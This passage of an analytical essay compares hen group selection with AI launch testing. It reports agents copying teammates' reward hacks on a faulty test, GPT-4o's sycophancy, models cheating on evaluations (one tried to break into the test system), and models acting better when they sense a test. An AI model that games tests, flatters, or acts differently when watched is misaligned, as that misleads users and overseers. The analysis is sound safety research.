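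They also found a 20% difference in survival between hens of the same generation at two locations. Any comparison across years is therefore doubtful, including the one from 68% to 8.8%, and the trial with all three lines side by side matters more.

Estimating direct and social effects separately takes records from about 250 to 500 groups, and the number of groups matters more than the number of hens. If each cage holds a single family, breeders can estimate only the total breeding value, because every hen is equally related to all her cage-mates. The total is usually enough for selection. But choosing whole families also increases inbreeding, so breeders have to limit how many parents come from each. DNA-based prediction could ease the problem of late information. *Genomic prediction of survival time in a population of brown laying hens* reports a substantially higher yearly response with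 genomic prediction than with the traditional scheme, even with a small set of reference birds.

Some breeding companies now routinely test families in groups. WATTAgNet's *Genomic selection programs prepare today's layers for varied environments* describes how they place each sire's daughters on several farms with different types of housing, because only some families do equally well everywhere.

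Beak trimming reduces the harm without any change in breeding, but it damages tissue and can cause lasting pain. Better housing is the other alternative. In 1994 a spokeswoman for People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Kinder, Gentler Hens For the '90s*, that breeding a less aggressive chicken was absurd when the real need was humane housing. The objection has some force, because Muir, Cheng and Croney themselves suggest that gentler hens might let farmers keep more birds in the same space.

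Hens still need to be gentler even in better housing. The European Union has banned conventional cages since 2012. In *Plumage condition in laying hens*, Brinker, Bijma and colleagues (2014) expected the ban to make feather pecking a bigger problem, especially in countries that also banned beak trimming. Hens outside cages have more freedom, but they live in large flocks, where pecking can spread and a victim meets many more unfamiliar hens.

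Griffing (1968) showed in *Selection in Reference to Biological Groups II* that even group selection no longer guarantees an improvement if breeders select in groups of one size and farmers keep groups of another. In the invented example, hen A has a total breeding value of −15 in a cage of four but +15 in a cage of two, where she harms only one other hen.

### Models that work among other agents

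An AI developer who tests each candidate model alone is like the company that tested hens in single cages. Many models now work as agents, planning and using tools with little human direction, and they often read and build on other agents' output. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tests whether this changes how often they cheat. It reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents running six commercial models.

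Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent failed the test or reported it, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file showing each member's previous submission and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

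That comparison could mislead, since teams with a cheat in the file may have had problems that were easier to cheat on. Other experiments avoid this by planting the cheat. For gpt-5.6-luna, one planted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. The starting rate was probably high because the instructions told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. On its own, that sentence led 30 of 68 solitary agents to cheat. So part of the gap between solitary agents and teams came from the instructions, and a developer could have found that part without testing a team.

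Two other models switched rank, as the hens did. With no cheat in the file, 9% of gpt-4.1 agents and 17% of gpt-5.6-terra agents cheated, a difference small enough to be chance. With one accepted cheat in the file, the rates were 86% and 58%. A developer who chose between them using only the first test would have picked gpt-4.1, the model that cheated more after another cheat had been accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the order of the models may depend on the setting.

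Infection is a closer comparison here than pecking. Ellen and colleagues treat disease as a social trait, in which an animal's susceptibility is its direct effect and its infectiousness its social effect. Vaid mostly measured susceptibility. Catching the cheats didn't fully stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated.

Agents can also improve each other's behavior. When one teammate had cheated and nobody objected, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one warning from an honest agent, 12 did, and after two warnings, 2 did. Warnings were much less effective once the check had accepted the cheat. An agent that gives such warnings resembles hen D, because it fails the faulty test but improves the behavior of the others.

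Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see the graded work of others. Applying this to the choice of which model to launch is an inference from the hen experiments and from Vaid's, neither of which compared candidates for release. A group-level launch test would have to measure both how other agents affect the candidate's behavior and how the candidate affects theirs. A planted file is enough to test the first. To measure the second, the developer could replace one member of a fixed team with the candidate and record the change in everyone's results. If a candidate in a team of 16 completes three more tasks than the agent it replaced, but each of the other 15 completes 0.3 fewer, the team completes 1.5 fewer tasks in total (3 − 15 × 0.3 = −1.5).

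When a team contains only copies of the candidate, the team's average already includes both effects, as it would in a cage of genetically identical hens. A rare fault is also more likely to appear in a larger team. If agents cheated independently at the 7% rate of an agent working alone, a team of four would contain at least one cheat 25% of the time, and a team of 16 would 69% of the time. The test should therefore use teams of about the size that customers will run.

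The developer must also score the teams on something they can't fake, as Muir did by counting eggs and dead hens. If the developer counted passes on tests the models could see, a team in which every model cheated would score highest. The score should therefore come from hidden tests, which Vaid also recommends using before a system accepts any work.

The time needed to test groups is a weaker objection for models than for hens, since a developer can run hundreds of teams without waiting a year for each result. Testing on a variety of tasks is harder. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in the networks of 256 agents, cheating reached 30% on one problem while all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next. The choice of teammates may matter as much as the choice of tasks. Between two hen crosses, the correlation of genetic effects was almost 1 for a hen's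 own survival but only 0.41 for effects on cage-mates. A candidate that works well with copies of itself could still do harm among another company's agents.

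## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, lists examples that users reported. ChatGPT praised a plan to sell "shit on a stick", and it said it was proud of a user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls.

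OpenAI's staff watched the early reactions over the weekend and changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI published a longer account on 2 May. It is the company's explanation of its own mistake and contains no test scores, but it describes what evidence the company had before the launch and how the company chose between conflicting results.

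### The evidence before the launch

| Evidence | What it covered | Role in the decision | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Could block a launch | No failure reported |
| Hallucination and deception tests | False statements and misleading behaviour | Mainly tracked progress | Not reported |
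| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Weighed | Generally good |
| Expert testing | How the model felt in use | Weighed | Some testers found it slightly off |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Weighed | Users seemed to like it |

No test in this list measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work wasn't part of the launch review. Yet the company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI therefore had a stated goal that it didn't measure, much as American dairy breeders wanted fertile cows for decades before USDA evaluated fertility.

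### The variant called "HH"

The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation. According to the investigation, daily and weekly return rates had become the main measure of ChatGPT's success, and a version known internally as "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and warned that it was too sycophantic, but management approved it.

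The Decoder names no source for the label, the warning or the approval. OpenAI's account doesn't mention HH or return visits, although return visits could be among the "usage patterns" the company tracked. These details are therefore less certain than the dates of the launch and rollback.

The two versions also conflict on whether anyone identified sycophancy specifically. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag it, and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. The newspaper reports that the Model Behavior team did name it. Both could be true if the team's warning was separate from the formal testing, but they imply different mistakes, because a vague feeling that something is off is a poor measurement of sycophancy, while a specific warning from the people who know the model's tone best is a fairly good one.

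The newspaper's account also implies that OpenAI chose among several variants. If HH beat other variants on return visits, OpenAI was selecting on that measure, as a breeder does, and not just deciding whether to release one finished update.

### Weights on the reward signals

The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

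This part of the case resembles selection on an index. If the total reward in training is a weighted sum of the signals, the total reward corresponds to the index and the weights correspond to its coefficients.

Adding a new signal can weaken an old one even if the old one's coefficient stays the same. If the primary signal has a coefficient of 1, and OpenAI adds an uncorrelated signal with the same variance and coefficient, the standard deviation of the total reward rises by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. The response formula divides by that standard deviation, so at the same intensity of selection, the primary signal's effect on sycophancy falls by about 29%.

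The new signal may also increase sycophancy, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Suppose the primary signal lowers sycophancy by 10 units, while the changes to feedback, memory and data raise it by 5, 4 and 3. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published the real ones.) With any one or two of the changes, there is still a net decrease, but all three together produce a net increase of 2 units.

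This would explain how changes that passed separately could fail together even if they did not interact. The feedback change alone would have cut the downward push from 10 to 5, and a sycophancy test at that stage could have shown the developer that half the safety margin was gone. Interactions may also have played some part. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy.

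### Weights in the launch decision

Before the launch, OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold an update with good scores because some expert testers felt uneasy about it. It launched the update, citing positive signals from users in the A/B test. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that OpenAI's biggest mistake appeared to be overruling the experts on the basis of automated evaluations and A/B tests.

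A single launch shows only that the experts' unease, multiplied by the weight OpenAI gave it, was too small to outweigh the other results, so the weight was not necessarily zero. A selection index would also have discounted the unease, because it was a very noisy measurement. Whether the right discount would have changed the decision depends on how much OpenAI valued candour (the absence of sycophancy) and how well it could measure candour.

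Suppose, with invented numbers, that the differences between updates and the models they replace have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one for both true user approval and true candour, with a correlation of −0.4 between the two. The A/B test measures approval with a reliability of 0.9, and the experts' impressions measure candour with a reliability of 0.2. An update scores one standard deviation above the old model in the A/B test, but its true candour is two standard deviations worse. The experts' expected score is then −2 × √0.2 = −0.89 standard deviations, which seems a fair translation of "slightly off". The developer launches the update if the index b′y is positive.

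| Value of candour (approval = 1) | Reliability of the candour check | Coefficient, A/B test | Coefficient, candour check | Index | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.95 | −0.02 | +0.96 | Launch |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.38 | +0.30 | Launch |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.77 | −0.37 | Withhold |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.82 | −0.63 | Withhold |

(The coefficients apply to scores in standard deviations.)

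If the developer doesn't value candour, the expert testers' unease has practically no influence. If it values candour as much as approval, their unease gets a coefficient more than half as large as the A/B test's, but the update still launches. OpenAI's decision could therefore have come from ignoring the testers or from giving them a reasonable weight. The update would be held back if candour were worth twice as much as approval. With equal values, it would also be held back if a test with a reliability of 0.8 replaced the testers' impressions, because the test would have a larger coefficient and would give the update a worse score, −1.79 instead of −0.89.

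The lack of a sycophancy test therefore looks like a more basic fault than the refusal to listen to the testers, at least if their warning was as vague as OpenAI describes. If they explicitly named sycophancy, as the newspaper reported, their warning was more reliable and the decision to launch is harder to defend.

Another problem with the A/B test is that OpenAI counted thumbs ratings as evidence for the launch after already using them as a reward in training. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings will probably earn more of them in a trial, whether or not it has become more useful. The test could measure approval very reliably and still have no chance of exposing a fault that approval had helped to create. A breeder who selected hens on single-cage records and then checked the result in single cages would have the same problem.

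### Was the fault in training, or was the decision rushed?

An alternative explanation is that training alone was to blame. Some of OpenAI's statements lend this some support. In its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Georgetown Law quotes Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour, as saying the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback from users.

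Training explains why the candidate was sycophantic but not why OpenAI released it, since the launch review exists to catch faults in training and some testers had noticed something was wrong. In terms of the Price equation, retraining made the trait worse and the launch decision failed to reject the result.

A faulty prompt may have contributed too. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, said the update first launched with a system message that had unintended effects. The new prompt on Sunday night reduced much of the harm, but OpenAI still withdrew the model the next day. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that prompts affect a model's output less than changes in post-training do. The prompt probably made an already sycophantic model worse.

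The evidence for haste is mostly circumstantial. Georgetown Law cites a Financial Times report from 10 April 2025 that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing, and notes that the company launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April before publishing a safety report. It also asks who authorised the GPT-4o update and how, neither of which OpenAI had disclosed.

More time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it differently. Another week of the same A/B test would have produced a more precise estimate of how much users liked the model, and so a stronger case for launching it. Staff needed to test for sycophancy or investigate why the testers were uneasy. But pressure to launch can keep people from investigating. It can also raise the weight on growth without anyone deciding to raise it, so haste and poor weighting aren't really competing explanations.

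Records of other launches could help to distinguish between these explanations. If OpenAI had also rejected similar warnings when it had plenty of time, haste would look less important. If OpenAI usually held back updates that testers warned about, and this one was an exception, the problem would look more like a lapse. OpenAI hasn't published such records.

### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI committed to treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. This goes further than giving the experts a larger coefficient, because good results elsewhere can't make up for a blocking failure.

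OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch review, rely more on hands-on testing, and sometimes run an opt-in "alpha" phase in which interested users could comment before release. Written comments may reveal faults that don't show up in a count of thumbs-up ratings, although people who volunteer to test a chatbot may not resemble its other users. For training, OpenAI planned to change how it collected feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In selection index terms, this replaces one measured trait with another that should be closer to what the company values.

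The March version restored by the rollback had its own problems with sycophancy, according to The Decoder. The newspaper identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Some of these cases occurred outside the few days of the April update. They don't establish that sycophancy caused each crisis, but they suggest that the previous version was itself too low a standard.

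### Sycophancy in later system cards

OpenAI publishes the results of many launch tests in system cards, which describe a model's risks and safeguards. The GPT-5 card of August 2025 includes sycophancy scores, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the slower reasoning version scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of the fast version's answers was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users than with GPT-4o.

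That is a large improvement on a trait that OpenAI had not measured at launch four months earlier. But the comparison is with the GPT-4o in use that summer, so it doesn't show how badly the April update would have scored. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. If similar graders produced the reward and the test results, the model may partly have learned to avoid what the graders recognise. *GPT-5s Are Alive* raises the longer-term concern that penalising obvious flattery could teach a model to flatter in ways that people don't notice, though it accepts that subtler flattery is a large improvement for now.

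Soon afterwards, users complained that GPT-5 was too formal, and within days OpenAI made it warmer. BGR's *AI Personality Changes* (2025) quotes the company as saying that "internal tests show no rise in sycophancy" compared with the earlier personality. OpenAI was at least checking for sycophancy when it changed the model's tone, which it had not done in April, but the announcement gave no scores.

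In October 2025 OpenAI added a test of emotional reliance, described in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. Emotional reliance overlaps with sycophancy but isn't the same thing, since a model can encourage a lonely user to see friends and still call that user's terrible business plan brilliant.

Some later system cards report emotional reliance but not sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) has no sycophancy score, and neither do the safety chapters of its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August update of ChatGPT's everyday models. OpenAI may still measure sycophancy internally, but outsiders can't track it across these launches.

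The August card does allow a comparison of related traits, because OpenAI ran the same tests on several earlier models. Simulated users held long, difficult conversations with each one, and the score is the share of the model's messages that complied with policy:

| | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.987 | 0.965 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.961 |
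| Self-harm | 0.816 | 0.839 | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.901 |

GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.911 on self-harm in its own March card but 0.816 in the August card, so anyone comparing the published figures could mistake a change in the test for a change in the models.

The violation rate on the self-harm test tripled, from 3.3% for the June update to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI called the increase statistically significant and launched the model, explaining that undesirable responses had not risen in online experiments. The new model made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three difficult sets of questions, and it still scored better on self-harm than any pre-June model in the table.

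In 2026, as in April 2025, OpenAI gave a favourable online trial more weight than a warning from another test. But in 2026 it looked for the harm in question during the trial, whereas in 2025 its A/B metrics had no adequate signal for sycophancy. A larger trial would be more reassuring, but OpenAI does not give the trial's size alongside the result. If the old model gave a harmful answer about self-harm in 1 of every 100,000 messages and the new one in 3, a trial with 100,000 messages for each model would have about a 22% chance of finding no increase. With a million messages each, the chance would be around 0.1%.

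The emotional reliance test has a similar weakness. Violations rose from 1.1% to 3.9%, but OpenAI didn't count the change as significant. A test that can't distinguish a more than threefold rise from chance will seldom give a company firm grounds for blocking a launch.

Significant declines on other safety tests haven't automatically stopped launches either. GPT-5.5 Instant's score fell from 0.867 to 0.703 on requests for gore and from 0.857 to 0.806 on sexual content. OpenAI still released the model, with filters for graphic erotic content and extra protections for users it believed to be under 18. No card shows that sycophancy has blocked a release, but a candidate that failed internally normally wouldn't get a card.

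OpenAI has introduced blocking tests for some other kinds of behaviour. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model had to pass alignment evaluations before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. At the public launch, OpenAI traded one result against another. Astra's written reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models, which made Astra harder to monitor, but OpenAI was confident enough to release it because it was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety and security restrictions.

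## How capability, safety and preference scores move together

Nobody can tell how much candour is lost by choosing a model for user approval without knowing how approval and candour vary together across candidates. A selection index records this in the tables P and G. No AI developer appears to have published such tables for its own candidates, so the evidence has to come from correlations across released models and from experiments in which researchers trained models to win approval and measured what else changed.

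### Correlations across released models

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared safety test scores with general capability in 26 chat models. They standardised each model's scores on twelve capability tests and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum on which the models differed most. This sum captured 70.8% of the variance, so they treated it as a capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety test, with every safety test scored so that higher meant safer.

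| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that a language model rates highly | 0.79 |
| BBQ Disambiguated | Answering questions about social groups when the text contains the answer | 0.77 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against an anonymous rival | 0.62 |
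| BBQ Ambiguous | Not falling back on stereotypes when the text doesn't contain the answer | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical behaviour in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

Capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other, so the tests at the top of the table were nearly as closely related to capability as another capability test would be. Ren and colleagues worried that a developer could train a bigger model and advertise the resulting rise in these scores as progress on safety. They titled their paper "Safetywashing" after this practice.

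A launch panel has more reason to worry about the bottom of the table. Ren and colleagues class any correlation below 0.40 as low, which puts sycophancy's −0.67 in the same group as 0.33. That suits their purpose, since nobody can pass off sycophancy that grows with capability as a safety improvement. But for a panel that selects on capability, −0.67 is a strong unfavourable correlation, stronger than the one between body weight and gait in turkeys.

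A trait's name is a poor guide to its correlation. Both BBQ tests concern bias, but their correlations have opposite signs. Calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, correlated with accuracy at 0.955 when measured with one common formula and at 0.20 with another. A developer therefore has to estimate P for the specific tests it uses.

These models are old, and the sycophancy result doesn't hold for every newer model. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4o, but its sycophancy score was about a third of GPT-4o's after OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. An unfavourable correlation found in earlier models may no longer apply once a developer works on the trait directly.

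The research group Epoch AI has newer data, though only on capability. Across 17 benchmarks, it found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. Because the agreement is so high, Epoch AI combines benchmarks into a single index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which places model capability and benchmark difficulty on one scale.

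These correlations affect any launch score that adds up test results, and they can give capability more influence than the developer intended. Suppose a score consists of ten standardised capability tests and one standardised safety test, all with equal coefficients. If the capability tests have correlations of 0.73 with each other and none with the safety test, the safety test contributes 1.3% of the score's variance rather than one-eleventh (9.1%).

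Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also looks for a second dimension in benchmark scores. The main component, on which every benchmark has a positive weight, captures about half the variance. The second is borderline significant compared with random data. Models score high on it if they are good at using computers and completing office tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Claude.

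Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one component dominates. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it raises every score. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want them all and developers work on them all. Anthropic's focus on coding agents produced models that weren't exceptional at advanced mathematics, which Epoch AI considers slight evidence for the contingent world. The distinction matters for forecasts because in a contingent world the covariances can change when developers' priorities do.

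### Correlations among one developer's candidates

Public correlations are calculated across models from different years and with different budgets. Epoch AI notes that pooling models released years apart raises the correlations, because such models differ on almost any task. A launch panel compares candidates of the same age from the same company, often trained from the same base model, so most of the differences that produce the public correlations are absent.

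The correlation can even have the opposite sign. In this invented example, three developers with different budgets each train three candidates, and each releases its most capable one. Each cell lists capability first, then honesty.

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 (released) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small developer | 48, 53 | 50, 49 | 52, 48 |
| Medium developer | 58, 63 | 60, 59 | 62, 58 |
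| Large developer | 68, 73 | 70, 69 | 72, 68 |

Across all nine models, capability and honesty have a correlation of 0.90, but within each company the correlation is −0.94. The covariance across all nine, 63.3, is the sum of 66.7 from differences between the companies' averages and −3.3 from differences within the companies. Only the within-company covariance is relevant to a launch decision.

Outsiders see only the three released models, among which each additional point of capability comes with one more point of honesty. A launch panel that relied on this pattern would expect the most capable candidate, which is 2 points above its company's average in capability, to be 2 points above average in honesty too, but it is 2 points below. Outsiders cannot tell from the public data that each of the three developers released its least honest candidate.

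Even a correlation that keeps its sign will usually be weaker among candidates than among public models. Suppose the candidates vary only a fifth as much in capability, while everything else that affects the safety score varies as before. A correlation of 0.77, the figure for BBQ Disambiguated, would fall to 0.23.

A developer can estimate the right correlation from its own records by subtracting each batch's average from the scores of the candidates in that batch and pooling the results. With one batch of five candidates, the standard error is about 0.5 for a correlation near zero, which is too large for the estimate to be useful. Twenty such batches would reduce the error to about 0.11 if the correlation stayed the same throughout.

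Comparing successive models from one company is closer to what a launch panel needs than comparing models from different companies, although successive models don't compete for the same launch. Anthropic's results don't follow a single pattern. In behaviour tests, Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5 slightly behind the earlier Mythos Preview, about level with Opus 4.8, and ahead of all its other previous models. Mythos 5.1 was even more capable than Mythos 5, but Anthropic called its results on harmful requests mixed by comparison.

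Claude Opus 5.5 improved on Opus 5 in coding, mathematics and science, but gave harmless answers to single requests slightly less often. In longer conversations it handled biological weapons topics better than Opus 5, but surveillance and influence operations worse. When Anthropic tested it as an agent without the usual safeguards, it helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison and refused malicious requests least often. Both results may reflect how readily the model complies with requests in general. If so, helping with legitimate tasks and refusing malicious ones have a strong unfavourable correlation, and a developer who selects for fewer needless refusals will also get a model that refuses fewer malicious requests.

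### Training models to please an audience

Experiments can show how selecting for approval changes other traits. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people with different biographies, each of whom chose the message they preferred. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on only the winning messages.

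This procedure is close to breeding because it selects the better of two messages, a selection intensity of 0.56, and passes the winners' features to the next model through training. El and Zou tested the trained models on new material and used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content. The table below gives win rates against the untrained model, in percentage points above 50%. The last column divides the change in false content by the gain in win rate.

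| Task and model | Gain in win rate | False content before | False content after | Change per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.1 | 0.9% | 1.4% | – |
| Sales, Llama | +6.3 | 2.3% | 2.4% | +0.02 |
| Elections, Qwen | +2.4 | 5.7% | 7.0% | +0.53 |
| Elections, Llama | +4.2 | 5.1% | 6.4% | +0.32 |
| Social media, Qwen | +5.4 | 1.7% | 4.0% | +0.42 |
| Social media, Llama | +2.8 | 7.8% | 6.6% | −0.40 |

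False content increased in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. But some of the changes are tiny. With 1,024 test products, Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to 15, which could easily be chance. The rise in Qwen's false social media posts, from about 17 to 41, is much more convincing.

The last column varies widely. On the social media task, the same selection made Qwen less truthful and Llama more truthful, so a developer couldn't safely apply one model's correlated response to another. Llama started with far more false content than Qwen, so it may have had more room to improve, though this is a guess.

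A second training method, which also taught the models to predict the audience's comments, gave slightly larger gains on average. False content in Qwen's posts reached 4.8% with this method. The abstract pairs a 6.3% sales gain from one method with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from the other. The run with the 14.0% rise had a sales gain of 5.9 points, and its share of deceptive pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60%.

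El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. Win rates rose again, and so did populist rhetoric, by 19% on average, and misleading sales pitches, by 18% on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The correlated response therefore depends on the audience as well as the model.

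El and Zou also checked the sales result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. That is very close to the simulated gain of 5.9 points for the same model, but it confirms only the gain in approval. They acknowledge that real customers can look up a product and punish a seller for false claims. The simulated customers had only the pitches.

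The choice of control is a more basic weakness. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, so some of the change may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from selecting winners. Fine-tuning another copy on randomly chosen messages would separate the two effects, as unselected flocks and herds did for breeders. It would also help to compare winning and losing messages before training. If winners contained more false claims than losers, the response formula would predict an increase in false claims after training, and the experiment could test how accurate that prediction was.

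*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) examines the same covariance in the other direction, by varying the flattery and measuring the approval. Participants got advice about conflicts with other people from either a sycophantic model or a non-sycophantic one. Those with the sycophantic model were less willing to repair the conflict. Yet in both studies that measured these responses, they rated the answers higher, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again. The sycophantic answers also mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain why participants were less willing to repair the conflict.

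Sycophancy therefore raised several measures that a developer might use as checks on each other. Combining ratings with return visits, as OpenAI may have done in the A/B test for the GPT-4o update, measures approval more precisely but doesn't protect against flattery. However, the studies measured what people intended to do just after the conversation, and some might change their minds after following bad advice.

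A developer can also cause the problem by training for something that sounds harmless. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that warmth training also makes models more sycophantic. The instructions for rewriting answers to be warmer required every factual detail to stay the same, so the training text shouldn't have taught the models new errors. A link between warmth and agreement seems a more likely cause, since people who comfort a friend often avoid contradicting them. But the instructions also asked for reassurance and for validation of the user's feelings, which is partway to agreeing with the user, so the sycophancy may be partly a direct result of the training and not purely a correlated response.

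Together these experiments make an unfavourable covariance between approval and candour quite likely, but they don't provide an estimate of G. They changed models by training, while a launch panel chooses among finished models, which may differ for other reasons.

### Noise, leaked questions and cheating

Reliability also depends on which models a developer compares. On a test of 500 questions where models score around 80%, the random choice of questions gives each score an error variance of 0.8 × 0.2 / 500, or 3.2 in squared percentage points. If public models have true scores with a standard deviation of 15 points, the reliability is 225 / 228.2, or 0.99. If one developer's candidates have a standard deviation of only 1 point, the reliability is 1 / 4.2, or 0.24.

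A test that is excellent for comparing companies can be nearly useless for choosing between candidates. The developer would need about 6,400 questions to reach a reliability of 0.8. Fewer might be enough if every candidate answered the same questions, because some questions are harder for all of them, and that part of the error cancels out when their scores are compared.

Leaked questions cause a different error. A model trained on the test questions scores high every time, so repeating the test makes the score look reliable. If all the candidates come from a base model trained on the leaked questions, their scores may rise by similar amounts and their ranking may stay the same. The ranking becomes less accurate when only some candidates were trained on the questions, for example because their fine-tuning data differed. Testing with new questions would reveal this, which is a reason to write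 some for each launch.

Models can also cheat on capability tests. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built an automatic monitor to detect this in its own tests, and it treats the detected rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. In one hacking test that was impossible to solve because it was misconfigured, a model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the testing system. When a cheat succeeds, it raises the capability score of the model that behaved worse. A developer who doesn't check for cheating may then select for it directly, and the higher scores will look like a gain in skill.

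### Models that recognise tests

Capable models often suspect they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

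*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure than whether a model considers that it might be in a test. Anthropic examined its models' internal states during behavioural audits and counted the transcripts in which recognising a test seemed to shape a real choice. The share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the recognition changed behaviour, or in which direction.

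A small experiment by the blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gives some idea of how large the effect could be. Peralice gave models a task designed to tempt them into a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

| | Took the shortcut, no notice | Took the shortcut, with notice |
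|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 looks better than its predecessor with or without the notice, but the notice doubles the gap from 23 points to 46. Even the 34% could underestimate the rate in real use, since the model may have detected signs of a test without being told. peralice calls the work very tentative and chose the sentence used as the notice because it seemed likely to have the largest effect. On an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, Fable 5.2 still exploited the flaw, and peralice's impression is that it lies and overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5.

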